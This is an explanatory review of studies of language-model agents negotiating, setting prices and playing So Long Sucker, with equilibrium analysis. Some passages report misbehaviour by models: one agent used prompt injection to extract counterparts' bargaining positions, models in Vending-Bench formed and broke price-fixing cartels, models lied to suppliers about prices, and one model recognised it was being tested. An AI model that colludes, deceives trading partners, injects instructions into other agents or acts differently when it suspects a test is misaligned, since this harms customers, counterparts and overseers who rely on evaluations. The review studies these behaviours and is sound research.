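### A competition between prompts

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition modelled on Axelrod's tournaments, but with prompts instead of programs. The 253 participants, from more than 50 countries, each wrote instructions for a negotiating agent and could test drafts beforehand. Every agent ran on GPT-4o mini, so the agents differed only in their prompts. In the final, each agent negotiated with every other agent in three scenarios, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations: the purchase of a chair, where price was the only issue, and a lease and a job offer, which had several issues. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, report that a later version of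 the study includes 182,812 negotiations and 286 prompt writers.

The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and a focus on self-interest). One researcher also rated a subset as a check. A prompt could score high on both scales. For example, a prompt for an agent to behave like an empathetic therapist received 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance.

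Vaccaro and colleagues then estimated the separate effect of each score. The table converts their estimates into the effect of moving from 0 to 100 on one scale while the other stays at 0. A dash means the effect was not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Warmth | Dominance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deals reached, price only | from 55% to 73% | – |
| Deals reached, several issues | from 57% to 73% | – |
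| Value claimed, price only | – | – |
| Value claimed, several issues, all negotiations | +259 points | – |
| Value claimed, several issues, completed deals | −61 points | +41 points |
| Value created, several issues, all negotiations | +547 points | – |
| Value created, several issues, completed deals | – | −11 points |

Warm agents did better because their negotiations broke down less often. In completed deals, very warm agents claimed about 3% less than very cold ones, and very dominant agents claimed about 2% more than very submissive ones. Dominance reduced total value by only about 0.3%. In the chair sale, neither warmth nor dominance reliably affected value claimed, even among completed deals, so these differences in value claimed apply only to the scenarios with several issues. Together, the warmth and dominance scores explain less than 1% of the variation between negotiations in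 value claimed or created.

The estimates may not measure the effect of warmth itself, because participants wrote their own prompts and the cold prompts may also have been careless. One prompt that scored 0 on both scales told its agent to negotiate as badly as possible. Adding or removing warmth in otherwise identical prompts would be a cleaner test.

The agent that claimed the most value used *prompt injection*, text meant to override another model's instructions, to make its counterparts reveal their bargaining positions. It did not win overall because the ranking also counted counterparts' ratings of the experience, and its ratings were in the bottom 4%. The agent with the best combined results prepared at length in private before negotiating and guarded its notes against prompt injection. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed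 and the 99th for value created.

### A market with real goods

*Project Deal* (2026) describes how Anthropic let agents trade its employees' belongings in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each employee had a budget of $100. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals for a week without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

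Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the market. In two of them, each participant was equally likely to be represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all four versions, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying it. The median price was $12. A broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. The market that led to real exchanges used only Opus, so nobody lost money by having the weaker model.

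The participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus, a majority small enough to be due to chance.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on its chance of selling or on the prices it paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, which explains almost all of the gain. These results are compatible with the competition, where dominance changed the value claimed in completed deals by about 2%. An effect that small would be undetectable in a market with a few hundred sales.

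### Why the rate of deals is a poor measure

An agent can reach a deal every time by accepting whatever the other side offers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, built a test called TERMS-Bench that separates reaching deals from getting good ones. Thirteen models each played 1,800 price negotiations against a scripted counterpart. The researchers knew the counterpart's reservation value, so they could calculate how much of the surplus each model obtained:

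share of surplus = deal rate × average share in completed deals.

| Player | Deals reached when possible | Share in completed deals | Share overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% | 61% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.2% | 36% | 19% |
| Simple rule: give up 30% of the remaining room at each offer | 99.9% | 39% | 39% |

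The simple rule makes deals as often as any model, but its share is little more than half of Claude's. A third of the games had no zone of possible agreement, so any deal in them would have been a mistake. Twelve of the 13 models never made a deal in these games, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one in 0.17% of them.

The results also raise doubt about how much warmth would help newer models. The prompt competition used only GPT-4o mini, by far the worst model at closing deals in TERMS-Bench. Almost a third of the competition's negotiations ended without a deal, so warm agents had a lot of room to do better. The 12 newer models in TERMS-Bench reached at least 95% of the possible deals without any instruction to be warm. Warmth may add few deals for them, and it may still slightly worsen their results in the deals they complete. Nobody has repeated the competition with a current model.

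The counterpart's tone put the newer models at a disadvantage. In some games the counterpart's messages reflected its real bargaining stance, and in others they carried little information. Every model got up to 6 percentage points less of the surplus when the messages were informative. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to models conceding too much after warm messages and reacting erratically to pressure.

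### Comparison with a known equilibrium

Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in a supply-chain negotiation with a known equilibrium. A seller makes goods for 30 each, and a buyer resells them for 60. The buyer knows whether average demand will be 80 units or 40, while the seller considers both equally likely. The two take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds, and the prompt tells each agent how patient both are.

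In equilibrium, a seller who goes first proposes a contract that only a high-demand buyer would accept. A low-demand buyer reveals its demand by making a counteroffer, which the seller accepts in round 2. A buyer who goes first reveals its demand in its opening offer, and the seller accepts at once. Across all conditions, equilibrium negotiations last 1.25 rounds on average. The table compares this with 2,160 negotiations in which each model played against a copy of itself.

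| | Equilibrium | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deals reached | 100% | 98.9% |
| Rounds needed | 1.25 | 2.98 |
| Share of the possible surplus obtained | 100% | 95.4% |
| The same share after discounting for delay | 96.4% | 66.2% |
| Buyer's part when only the seller is patient (δ of 0.4 and 0.9) | 13% | 40% |
| Buyer's part when only the buyer is patient (δ of 0.9 and 0.4) | 91% | 71% |

The models took longer partly because sellers who went first didn't try to separate the two kinds of buyer. They offered 60.5 units on average, about halfway between high and low demand, and then adjusted. The apparently severe loss from delay depends entirely on the patience stated in the prompt. Three rounds between real agents would take seconds, and Liang and Xu treat the discounted figure as a stress test.

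The models divided the surplus more equally than theory predicts and gained little by moving first. Buyers got 54.1% of the surplus when they made the opening offer and 52.8% when they did not. Rubinstein's formula, which assumes that both sides know the demand, gives an average gap of about eight percentage points for the same levels of patience.

When flagship models bargained against copies of themselves, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had the most lopsided results, with the buyer getting 91% of the surplus. That could reflect strong buying or weak selling, but Qwen3-Max also kept only 27% of the surplus when selling to other companies' flagship models, so it is a weak seller. Gemini 3 Pro got 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one got more in either role, as Opus did in Anthropic's market. But Qwen3-Max's results show that a flagship model can still negotiate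 poorly in one role.

The older models also accepted contracts that lost them money, despite instructions not to. GPT-4o mini's negotiations ended in a contract unprofitable for one side 36% of the time. This never happened with the three flagship models. These unprofitable contracts still count as successes in the deal rate.

Liang and Xu suggest that a company could improve its results by choosing how patient to tell its agent to be, since patience had the largest effect on the split. But the program also gave the agent's patience figure to the other side as a fact. In a real negotiation, a company could only claim that its agent was patient, and the other side would have little reason to believe it, because impatient companies would make the same claim.

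### Similar gains, different conduct

Two groups can earn about the same total while bargaining in very different ways. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 216 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and specially written Bayesian agents in a trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player has its own secret value, from $0.10 to $1, for each of the other colours. On each of nine turns, one player proposes a swap of one colour for another, and the other two accept or decline. Players cannot send each other messages.

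A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to the other players' possible values. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, and after each response it rules out the values that don't fit that response. It accepts any trade that benefits it. Each group contained only one kind of player. The table gives results for the version with three colours.

| Players | Share of the possible gains | Proposer's average gain per accepted trade | Chips offered per chip requested, accepted trades |
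| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.4 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.9 |

People tended to propose equal swaps, and many said afterwards that they had tried to be fair. GPT-4o gave away nearly two chips for each one it received and gained about a third as much per accepted proposal as people did. This barely reduced its group's total, because the chips one agent gave up went to another copy of the same model. Llama's tendency to order the cheap meal in the Diner's Dilemma was harmless for the same reason until it played with other models. Qian and colleagues warn that tougher opponents could exploit GPT-4o's generosity, but they did not test mixed groups.

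The Bayesian agents' success also depended on who else was playing. Other players often declined their demanding proposals, but the agents learned from each refusal, and another Bayesian agent would accept any offer that gave it even a small profit. People might well refuse such an offer as unfair.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are 2024 models that their developers have since replaced, so the figures are weak evidence of how current models trade. The researchers also tested two somewhat newer small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini. Both models earned less than GPT-4o, and about 90% of their proposals were one-for-one chip swaps.

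### Invented outside offers

A seller who has no other buyer can claim to have one. This is also cheap talk, and an exaggerated claim can backfire. In the earlier house example, a seller who insists on more than $235,000 will lose the sale.

Shah and colleagues had four small OpenAI models each negotiate that sale 100 times against a copy of itself. They found that o4-mini invented an outside alternative 7% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 5%, compared with 3% for people. These differences are too small to show that models bluff more than people. The models invented alternatives more often when the prompt left out the details of the house and its neighbourhood, perhaps because they had fewer true arguments to use.

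The sellers' honesty affected the outcome more visibly. When selling, three of the four models often revealed their reservation price early, against their instructions. GPT-4.1-mini pairs and GPT-4o mini pairs both settled at a median of $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole surplus. All four models are now old, so their bluffing rates and disclosures may not be typical of current agents. Newer models have lied to suppliers in a simulated vending business, which the next section covers.

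### Bargaining with the same agents again

Most of these negotiations were single encounters, in which a reputation for honesty or generosity has no value. When the same parties meet again, they can also use what they learned about each other's limits. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) tests this over a simulated year of buying from the same suppliers. A supplier's minimum price stays the same, so it can be no higher than the lowest price an agent has ever obtained from that supplier. The agent should open the next negotiation at or below that price, but it has to keep its own records because the program does not provide reminders of past deals. The method is less reliable with dishonest suppliers, some of whom deliberately inflate their minimum.

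Small errors can accumulate over a series of negotiations. In one version of TERMS-Bench, agents carried their cash and their beliefs about suppliers between negotiations and paid running costs. Five of the seven models tested never went bankrupt, while GPT-4o mini went bankrupt in half its sessions.

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents can learn whom to trust. Five agents negotiate a series of projects. Each project has five issues with four options each, so there are 1,024 possible contracts, and a contract needs four of the five votes to pass. One agent has the secret goal of making every negotiation fail, which it must hide behind plausible objections. After each project, the agents score one another's trustworthiness, and only these scores carry over to the next project.

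The agents identified the saboteur within a few projects, but this alone did not significantly increase agreement. When the prompt also explained how to use the scores, the agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points. The voting rule may partly explain why identifying the saboteur was not enough. If the saboteur always votes no, a contract needs the votes of all four honest parties, so they still have to find terms that suit them all.

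A higher agreement rate was not always better. In the baseline games, GPT-5.4 Mini with reasoning off reached agreement 99.5% of the time, but the rate of agreements in which a party accepted less than it would have had without a deal was 67.8%. With reasoning on, the rates were 95.5% and 14.7%. Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning reached agreement only 41.5% of the time and never accepted such a deal.

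## Price agreements between competing sellers

Sellers who compete for the same customers can all gain by keeping their prices high. Each would gain even more by charging slightly less than the others, so they face a social dilemma. Unlike in most of the earlier games, their cooperation harms the customers, who are outside the game.

### How many sellers can hold a high price

Suppose n sellers offer identical goods that cost them all the same to supply. Customers buy from the cheapest seller and divide evenly between sellers tied for the lowest price. Economists call this *Bertrand competition*. In a single round it drives the price down to cost, because if all the sellers charged the same higher price, any one of them could take the whole market by charging slightly less.

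Now suppose the sellers meet repeatedly and earn a total profit of M per round at some higher price. A seller that keeps to this price earns M/n each round. A seller that undercuts it earns almost M once and then, if the others play grim trigger, nothing. Keeping to the price is at least as good when

(M/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ M, and so δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 1/2 for two sellers, 2/3 for three, 3/4 for four and 4/5 for five. It rises because each extra seller shrinks everyone's share of the profit at the high price but leaves the reward for undercutting unchanged.

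Slow detection also makes the price harder to hold. If the others need k rounds to notice a cut, the undercutter collects M in each of those rounds, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. With five sellers and a delay of three rounds, δ must be at least 0.93.

Because M cancels out, sellers patient enough to sustain one price above cost can sustain any other, up to the price a monopolist would charge. They still have to settle on one, which they do by talking in an *explicit* agreement. In *tacit* coordination they never communicate, and each seller infers from the others' prices what they will tolerate. A promise to hold a price is cheap talk, so the threshold for δ is the same in both cases. The legal position differs because an antitrust violation generally requires an agreement, as Lee (2026) notes in *Who Leads and Who Collects*.

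### Two sellers who cannot talk

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested tacit coordination between two copies of GPT-4. Each copy set the price of one product for 300 periods. It saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 periods, together with plans and insights it had written for itself. The prompt told it to maximise long-run profit and gave its unit cost, but did not mention that its rival was a language model.

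The two products differ slightly, so a cheaper seller does not take every customer. With a unit cost of 1, seller 1 sells

q₁ = 100 e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. In the one-round Nash equilibrium both charge 1.47 and earn 22.3 each. A monopolist who owned both products would charge 1.92 and earn 33.8 on each. If one seller charges the monopoly price, the other's best reply is about 1.66, which earns it 41.2. Under grim trigger, the sellers can therefore hold the monopoly price if

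δ ≥ (41.2 − 33.8)/(41.2 − 22.3) ≈ 0.39.

This is below the 1/2 for identical goods because undercutting wins fewer customers here.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, P1 and P2, with 21 runs each. P1 repeated that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". P2 encouraged risky experiments and reminded the agent that lower prices usually increase sales. Both led to *supracompetitive* prices, meaning prices above the one-round equilibrium. P2 agents charged an average of 1.69 over the last 50 periods. P1 agents charged substantially more, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and their joint profits came close to the maximum.

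P2's reminder gave the agents no new information. When the researchers asked fresh P1 agents whether undercutting a competitor typically leads to selling more, all 20 answered yes. The prompt seems to have changed which considerations the agents focused on.

The result also holds for a model newer than GPT-4. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 condition with GPT-5.2, whose prices averaged 1.79, with a median of 1.72. Profits rose, but by less than would be expected at these prices. Two sellers who both charged 1.79 would earn 32.5 each, but the GPT-5.2 sellers averaged 27.2, so their prices must often have been far apart or too high.

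Not every model raises prices under both prompts. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. P1 again led to higher prices than P2, but 24% of P1 runs did not exceed the equilibrium price, and the P2 average was below it. Garra also tried three remedies. A warning in the prompt reduced but did not eliminate high prices under P1. Deducting expected legal damages from profits brought P1 prices close to the equilibrium, and adding a third seller that priced at random pushed prices lower still.

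### Fear of price wars

Fish and colleagues suspected that the agents kept prices high to avoid retaliation. They searched 88,419 sentences from the agents' plans and found only 239 that mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and about 60% of those came from P1 agents.

To test whether such sentences influence prices, the researchers rewound each run to an early period, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights and let it choose again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, the price fell by 0.038. Erasing the insights cannot explain changes in opposite directions, so the content of the plans affects the price. But the effect is too small to explain most of the gap between the agents' prices and the equilibrium, which was about 0.22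 for P2 and larger for P1.

The agents retaliated only mildly. In a regression on the later periods, a P1 agent lowered its price by about 1 cent after its rival cut by 10 cents, and by about 2 cents in the long run if the cut lasted. By this estimate, if a seller permanently cut its price from the monopoly level of 1.92 to 1.66, its rival would drop only to about 1.87, and the undercutter would earn about 39 per period instead of 34. Average responses to small changes may understate an agent's reaction to a sudden deep cut. But when Fish and colleagues paired a P1 agent with a P2 agent, the P2 agent charged less and earned more.

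High prices in these runs therefore seem to reflect shared caution more than the equilibrium derived above, in which punishment makes undercutting unprofitable. The agents seem to have kept prices high to avoid price wars that their opponents were unlikely to wage, so a rival willing to undercut them can exploit this caution.

Another result fits the theory poorly. Fish and colleagues told some agents that earlier profits were always preferable to later ones, which should have weakened the threat of future retaliation. Prices stayed at 1.69, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. However, the researchers did not tell the agents how strongly to prefer early profits, and any discount factor δ above 0.39 is enough to sustain even the monopoly price.

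### Sellers with different patience, information or models

Competing firms are unlikely to use identical agents with identical instructions. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied these conditions one at a time. Most of the sellers ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. The researchers set how patient each seller was by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit. The table shows how far prices ended above the competitive level.

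| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two short-sighted | about 0% |
| Two with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| Two patient, one on a larger model (32 billion and 14 billion parameters) | 21% |
| One patient, one using Q-learning, an older trial-and-error method | 2% or 8% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
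| Five patient | 3% |

The theory correctly predicts the direction of the first four results. Each seller's δ must meet the threshold, so one impatient seller is enough to undermine a high price. A seller that can't see its rival's past prices is slower to detect undercutting, which raises the threshold.

Keppo and colleagues also argue that differences in patience in themselves disrupt coordination, but their figures do not establish this. A mixed pair's 10% is close to the midpoint between 22% and 0%, as it would be if each agent priced according to its own instructions. Evidence for the claim would be a mixed pair pricing lower than two agents that share an intermediate horizon.

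The results for three to five sellers are also hard to interpret. Prices fell with the fourth and fifth seller, as the formula suggests, but a very patient seller would meet even the five-seller threshold of 0.8. The larger groups may have failed because they could not find a common price without talking. Part of the rise to 36% may come from the baseline the researchers used, the competitive price, which falls when a seller is added.

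Lee varied the model instead. Four sellers ran on the cheapest versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning at its lowest setting and a shortened form of P1 as the prompt. Lee tested every market with one model, every market split evenly between two, and one with all four, in 20 runs of 200 periods each. The outcome measure was the share of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing:

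share = (average profit − equilibrium profit) / (monopoly profit − equilibrium profit).

All-Claude markets obtained 79% of it, all-Gemini markets 72%, all-DeepSeek markets 24% and all-GPT markets none. On average, mixed markets did not differ significantly from uniform ones. Markets that included Gemini tended to be more collusive than the uniform markets of the models in them, because Gemini set the highest opening price and kept its price high. Claude had the opposite effect, because it lowered its price when its rivals did. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average uniform market.

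Gemini was the seller most committed to a high price and raised the price for everyone, but it earned less from this than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less. Gemini responded to a new undercut with a price cut only about one time in five. The high price lasted without much punishment, as it did with Fish and colleagues' P1 agents.

### Where the pricing studies agree

Keppo and colleagues call collusion fragile, while Lee finds that mixing models hardly changes the average level of collusion. These results are compatible because most of the breakdowns Keppo and colleagues found came from differences in patience, information or learning method, which Lee held constant. When Keppo and colleagues changed only model size, the price barely moved, from 22% to 21%.

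The choice of measure matters more than either title suggests. Lee's all-GPT sellers earned no extra profit because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. The high prices harmed customers without benefiting the sellers. These markets would rank among the most collusive if judged by price alone, even though they show no collusion when judged by profit.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that the way a firm connects a model to its market can determine whether prices stay high. Their main tests used identical goods, for which competition in a single round drives the price down to about cost. When two agents each chose a new price every period from the full record of both sellers' prices, as in Fish and colleagues' study, they kept prices high. When each agent instead received a summary of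 its own past profits every 25 periods and returned a set of probabilities, from which a program drew the prices, the two moved towards the competitive price.

The second arrangement changes the information, the form of the answer and the time between decisions all at once, so it does not show which change caused the result. It still shows that a regulator could not judge a pricing agent from its model and prompt alone. It also makes the other experiments weaker evidence about real firms, which may prefer to query a model less often because each query costs money.

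All five groups found that language models can hold prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages. The size of the effect varies so much with the prompt, the model and the flow of information that no single figure describes it.

### Rival vending machines with email

*Vending-Bench*, a test by the company Andon Labs, gives an agent $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints, and its score is its final bank balance. According to TechFeed, a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In *Vending-Bench Arena*, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email each other, trade goods and send money. In the July 2026 round, the agents knew that their rivals were AI agents, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine.

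Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the Arena in February 2026. According to Claude World, the model recruited all three rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. A single proposal thus settled which prices to hold, which sellers that don't communicate have to work out by trial and error.

Its successor Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) quotes the model declining to join a rival in raising prices because this was "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons for refusing. A model that refuses because of the risk may agree to raise prices if it comes to think that nobody will enforce the rules.

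Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in a June round against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The model also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other internal business simulations. In one passage, it planned to make a competitor a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

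### Agreements made and undercut

In July 2026 Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed on minimum prices and then undercut them. Reece (2026) recounts an episode, reported by TechCrunch, in which all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and after the others agreed, it lowered its own price to $2.14.

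The margin at the agreed price was 65 cents. If customers had cared only about price, Sol could have cut its price by one cent and earned 64 cents from every customer instead of 65 cents from a third of them. This is the temptation in the formula for n = 3, and only the prospect of losing later profits can offset it.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. These are counts rather than rates, so they do not show which model was least reliable per agreement. But with 14 breaches in total, the sellers must have kept making new agreements after old ones had failed, and such forgiveness weakens the deterrent that a lasting agreement needs.

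Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (24 September 2026) describes a later round of four games in which none of the three models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about 30 times and decided against it every time. Opus 5, by contrast, had suggested or joined a cartel in each of its six Arena games.

The table gives the average final balances in the July and September rounds. The solo results come from a separate test in which each model has a location to itself, so they are not Arena earnings.

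| Model | Playing alone | In the Arena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | $9,619 | about $7,400 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | – | about $3,200 |
| GPT-6 Sol (September) | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 (September) | $10,537 | $7,930 |

The July agreements do not seem to have raised their members' profits. The three sellers ended with about $17,600 in total, compared with $26,554 for the three that did not collude in September. Better models could explain some of this gap, although Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 when playing alone and better in the Arena. Because the rivals differed in each round, these figures can't measure how much the agreements were worth.

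A model that refused to fix prices could still lie in other dealings. All three September models lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, which its current supplier had refused to accept, and the new supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and Grok 4.7 also lied to rivals.

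### An auction with a chat channel

Price agreements also appear in a much shorter game. The forum post *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes an eight-round auction with three buyers and three sellers, all language models instructed to maximise profit. The agents could message each other, and every model tested used the messages to negotiate minimum prices and press the others to keep to them.

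Eight rounds leave little time to punish a seller that undercuts the agreed price. If the agents knew the game's length, backward induction would rule out a price floor even in the first round, so these cartels resemble the cooperation many models show in prisoner's dilemmas of fixed length.

Models can keep auction prices below the competitive level even without a chat channel in which to agree on explicit terms. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. In a single round, competition should push both bids up to the item's full value and leave no profit. Agents made an average of 11.5% of the item's value per auction when their prompt pointed out that lower winning bids mean higher profits, and 0.6% when it pointed out that higher bids win more often.

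### Few games, a strong instruction and signs of a test

An Arena game contains thousands of messages, but the agents influence one another throughout, so each game provides only one independent observation of whether a cartel forms. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, which is compatible with an underlying rate from about 43% to 95%. If the September models formed cartels in half of all games, they would have a 6% chance of forming none in four games.

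The contrast between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 is stronger. Opus 5 joined a cartel in all six of its games, and Opus 5.5 joined none in its four. If the two were equally likely to join a cartel in any game, this split would have a probability of about 1 in 200. The rivals also changed, which could have affected the result because a cartel needs willing partners. But Opus 5.5 repeatedly refused in its reasoning, which suggests that the model itself had changed.

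The instruction given to the agents limits this evidence more seriously. Vending-Bench prompts have instructed agents to "do whatever it takes" to maximise their bank balance, and a milder sentence about maximising points was enough to make several models defect in Pal and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas. The cartels are therefore weak evidence of what a model would do if its owner asked it to run an honest business, but better evidence of how it interprets a goal with no stated limits. That case is realistic, since a shop owner may ask for more profit without thinking to forbid price-fixing. The instruction also cannot explain why some models colluded and others refused under the same rules.

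Models may also recognise that the business is simulated. This could make collusion more likely, because a model that believes no real customer will pay the higher price can excuse it as part of a game. It could also make collusion less likely, because a model that expects to be tested may behave better than it would in a real shop. Opus 4.8 sometimes reasoned about what punishments the simulation might contain.

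Recent models have given Andon Labs good reason to worry that they recognize its tests. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 knew during its solo runs that it was being tested and recalled details from the paper describing the test. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders, bargained weakly and finished twelfth. Some of its suspicions were correct, since the simulation includes dishonest suppliers and planned bankruptcies. Such caution could easily make a model reject a rival's offer to fix prices too, and its refusal would then be weak evidence of how it would respond to a real competitor.

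## So Long Sucker, a game in which every alliance must end

A price cartel can last as long as its members are patient, because they all profit from it at the same time. An alliance is less secure when the partners want a prize they cannot all have. So Long Sucker, a board game John Nash and three other game theorists devised in 1950, is an extreme case. Only one of its four players can win, and a player who gets no help from opponents will not last long.

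### Why someone can always make a better offer

Suppose A, B and C have 100 points to divide, and any division that two of them vote for takes effect. A and B might take 50 each and leave C with nothing. C can then offer B 60 and keep 40, which both prefer. A now has nothing, so A offers C an even split, and C accepts because 50 is more than 40. B is then left out and can make the next offer.

This can go on for ever because no division is safe. Game theorists call a division safe if no group of players could get more for all its members by acting together, and the set of safe divisions is the *core*. Let a, b and c be the three players' points. Any two players control the whole 100, so they can improve on a division unless they already have 100 between them. A division in the core would have to satisfy

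a + b ≥ 100, a + c ≥ 100 and b + c ≥ 100.

Adding these gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 300, so the players would need at least 150 points. Because they have only 100, the core is empty.

Binding contracts could stop the cycle, because the first two players to sign one would have to keep their deal. But So Long Sucker has no binding contracts, and players cannot divide the prize.

### How the game works

Hausner, Nash and colleagues (1964), in *So Long Sucker*, give these rules:

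- Each player starts with seven chips of one colour. All chips stay in view.
- To move, a player puts any chip it holds on the table or on top of a pile. It then gives the next move to any player whose colour is not in that pile. If all the colours are there, the move goes to the player whose latest chip lies deepest.
- Two chips of the same colour in a row capture the pile for the player of that colour, who destroys one chip, keeps the rest and moves next.
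- Chips of another player's colour are *prisoners*. Their holder may play them, destroy them or give them away, but cannot take back a gift.
- A player who receives the move and has no chips is out, unless someone donates a prisoner.
- The last player left wins, even with no chips.
- Players may agree on anything at the table, and breaking an agreement carries no penalty.

Players need allies because others decide when they move and whether they survive without chips. De Carufel and Jerade (2024) give an example in *So Long Sucker* in which Yellow has the move but few chips. Red asks Yellow to start a new pile with a blue chip and pass the move to Red, so that Red can capture another pile. In return, Red promises Yellow the yellow chip in the captured pile. Red could not be sure of the capture without Yellow's help, but Yellow has to act first, and Red could then keep the chip.

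Every alliance has to end by the time two players remain. De Carufel and Jerade work out which positions with two players left are winning ones. A skilled player could use this knowledge when three are left, trying to eliminate the opponent it could not beat in the final round and keep the one it could. The opponent it plans to keep and beat has good reason to change sides first, as in the vote over 100 points.

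Betrayal does not require deception, however. A commenter on the forum post *So Long Sucker* pointed out that players could openly offer a deal that includes a chance of betrayal, and win by making better deals than their opponents. The number of games a model wins therefore does not measure how often it lies successfully.

### Short and long games between four models

In January 2026 an independent developer had Gemini 3 Flash play against three open-weight models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. The models could send public messages and use an optional "think" tool to write private notes. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (January 2026) reports 162 games. A later version reports 146, apparently because it leaves out 16 games in which Gemini played only against copies of itself.

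In the January report, GPT-OSS won 67% of games with three chips per player and 10% of games with seven, while Gemini's win rate rose from 9% to 90%. The developer's later page, *SLS-Bench v1*, revises the seven-chip figures to 20% for GPT-OSS and 70% for Gemini, and adds the number of games played at each length. The table converts the later page's percentages into numbers of wins.

| Chips per player | Average turns | Games | GPT-OSS | Gemini | Qwen3 | Kimi K2 |
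| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 17 | 43 | 29 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 37 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 55 | 10 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| All | – | 73 | 39 | 19 | 11 | 4 |

Gemini's rise in long games is probably not luck, because a player with a one-in-four chance of winning each game would win seven or more out of ten only about 0.4% of the time. But seven wins in ten games are compatible with a true win rate from 35% to 93%, and the table covers only half of the 146 games. *SLS-Bench v1* calls its rankings "not rigorous" because the models did not all face the same opponents under the same settings.

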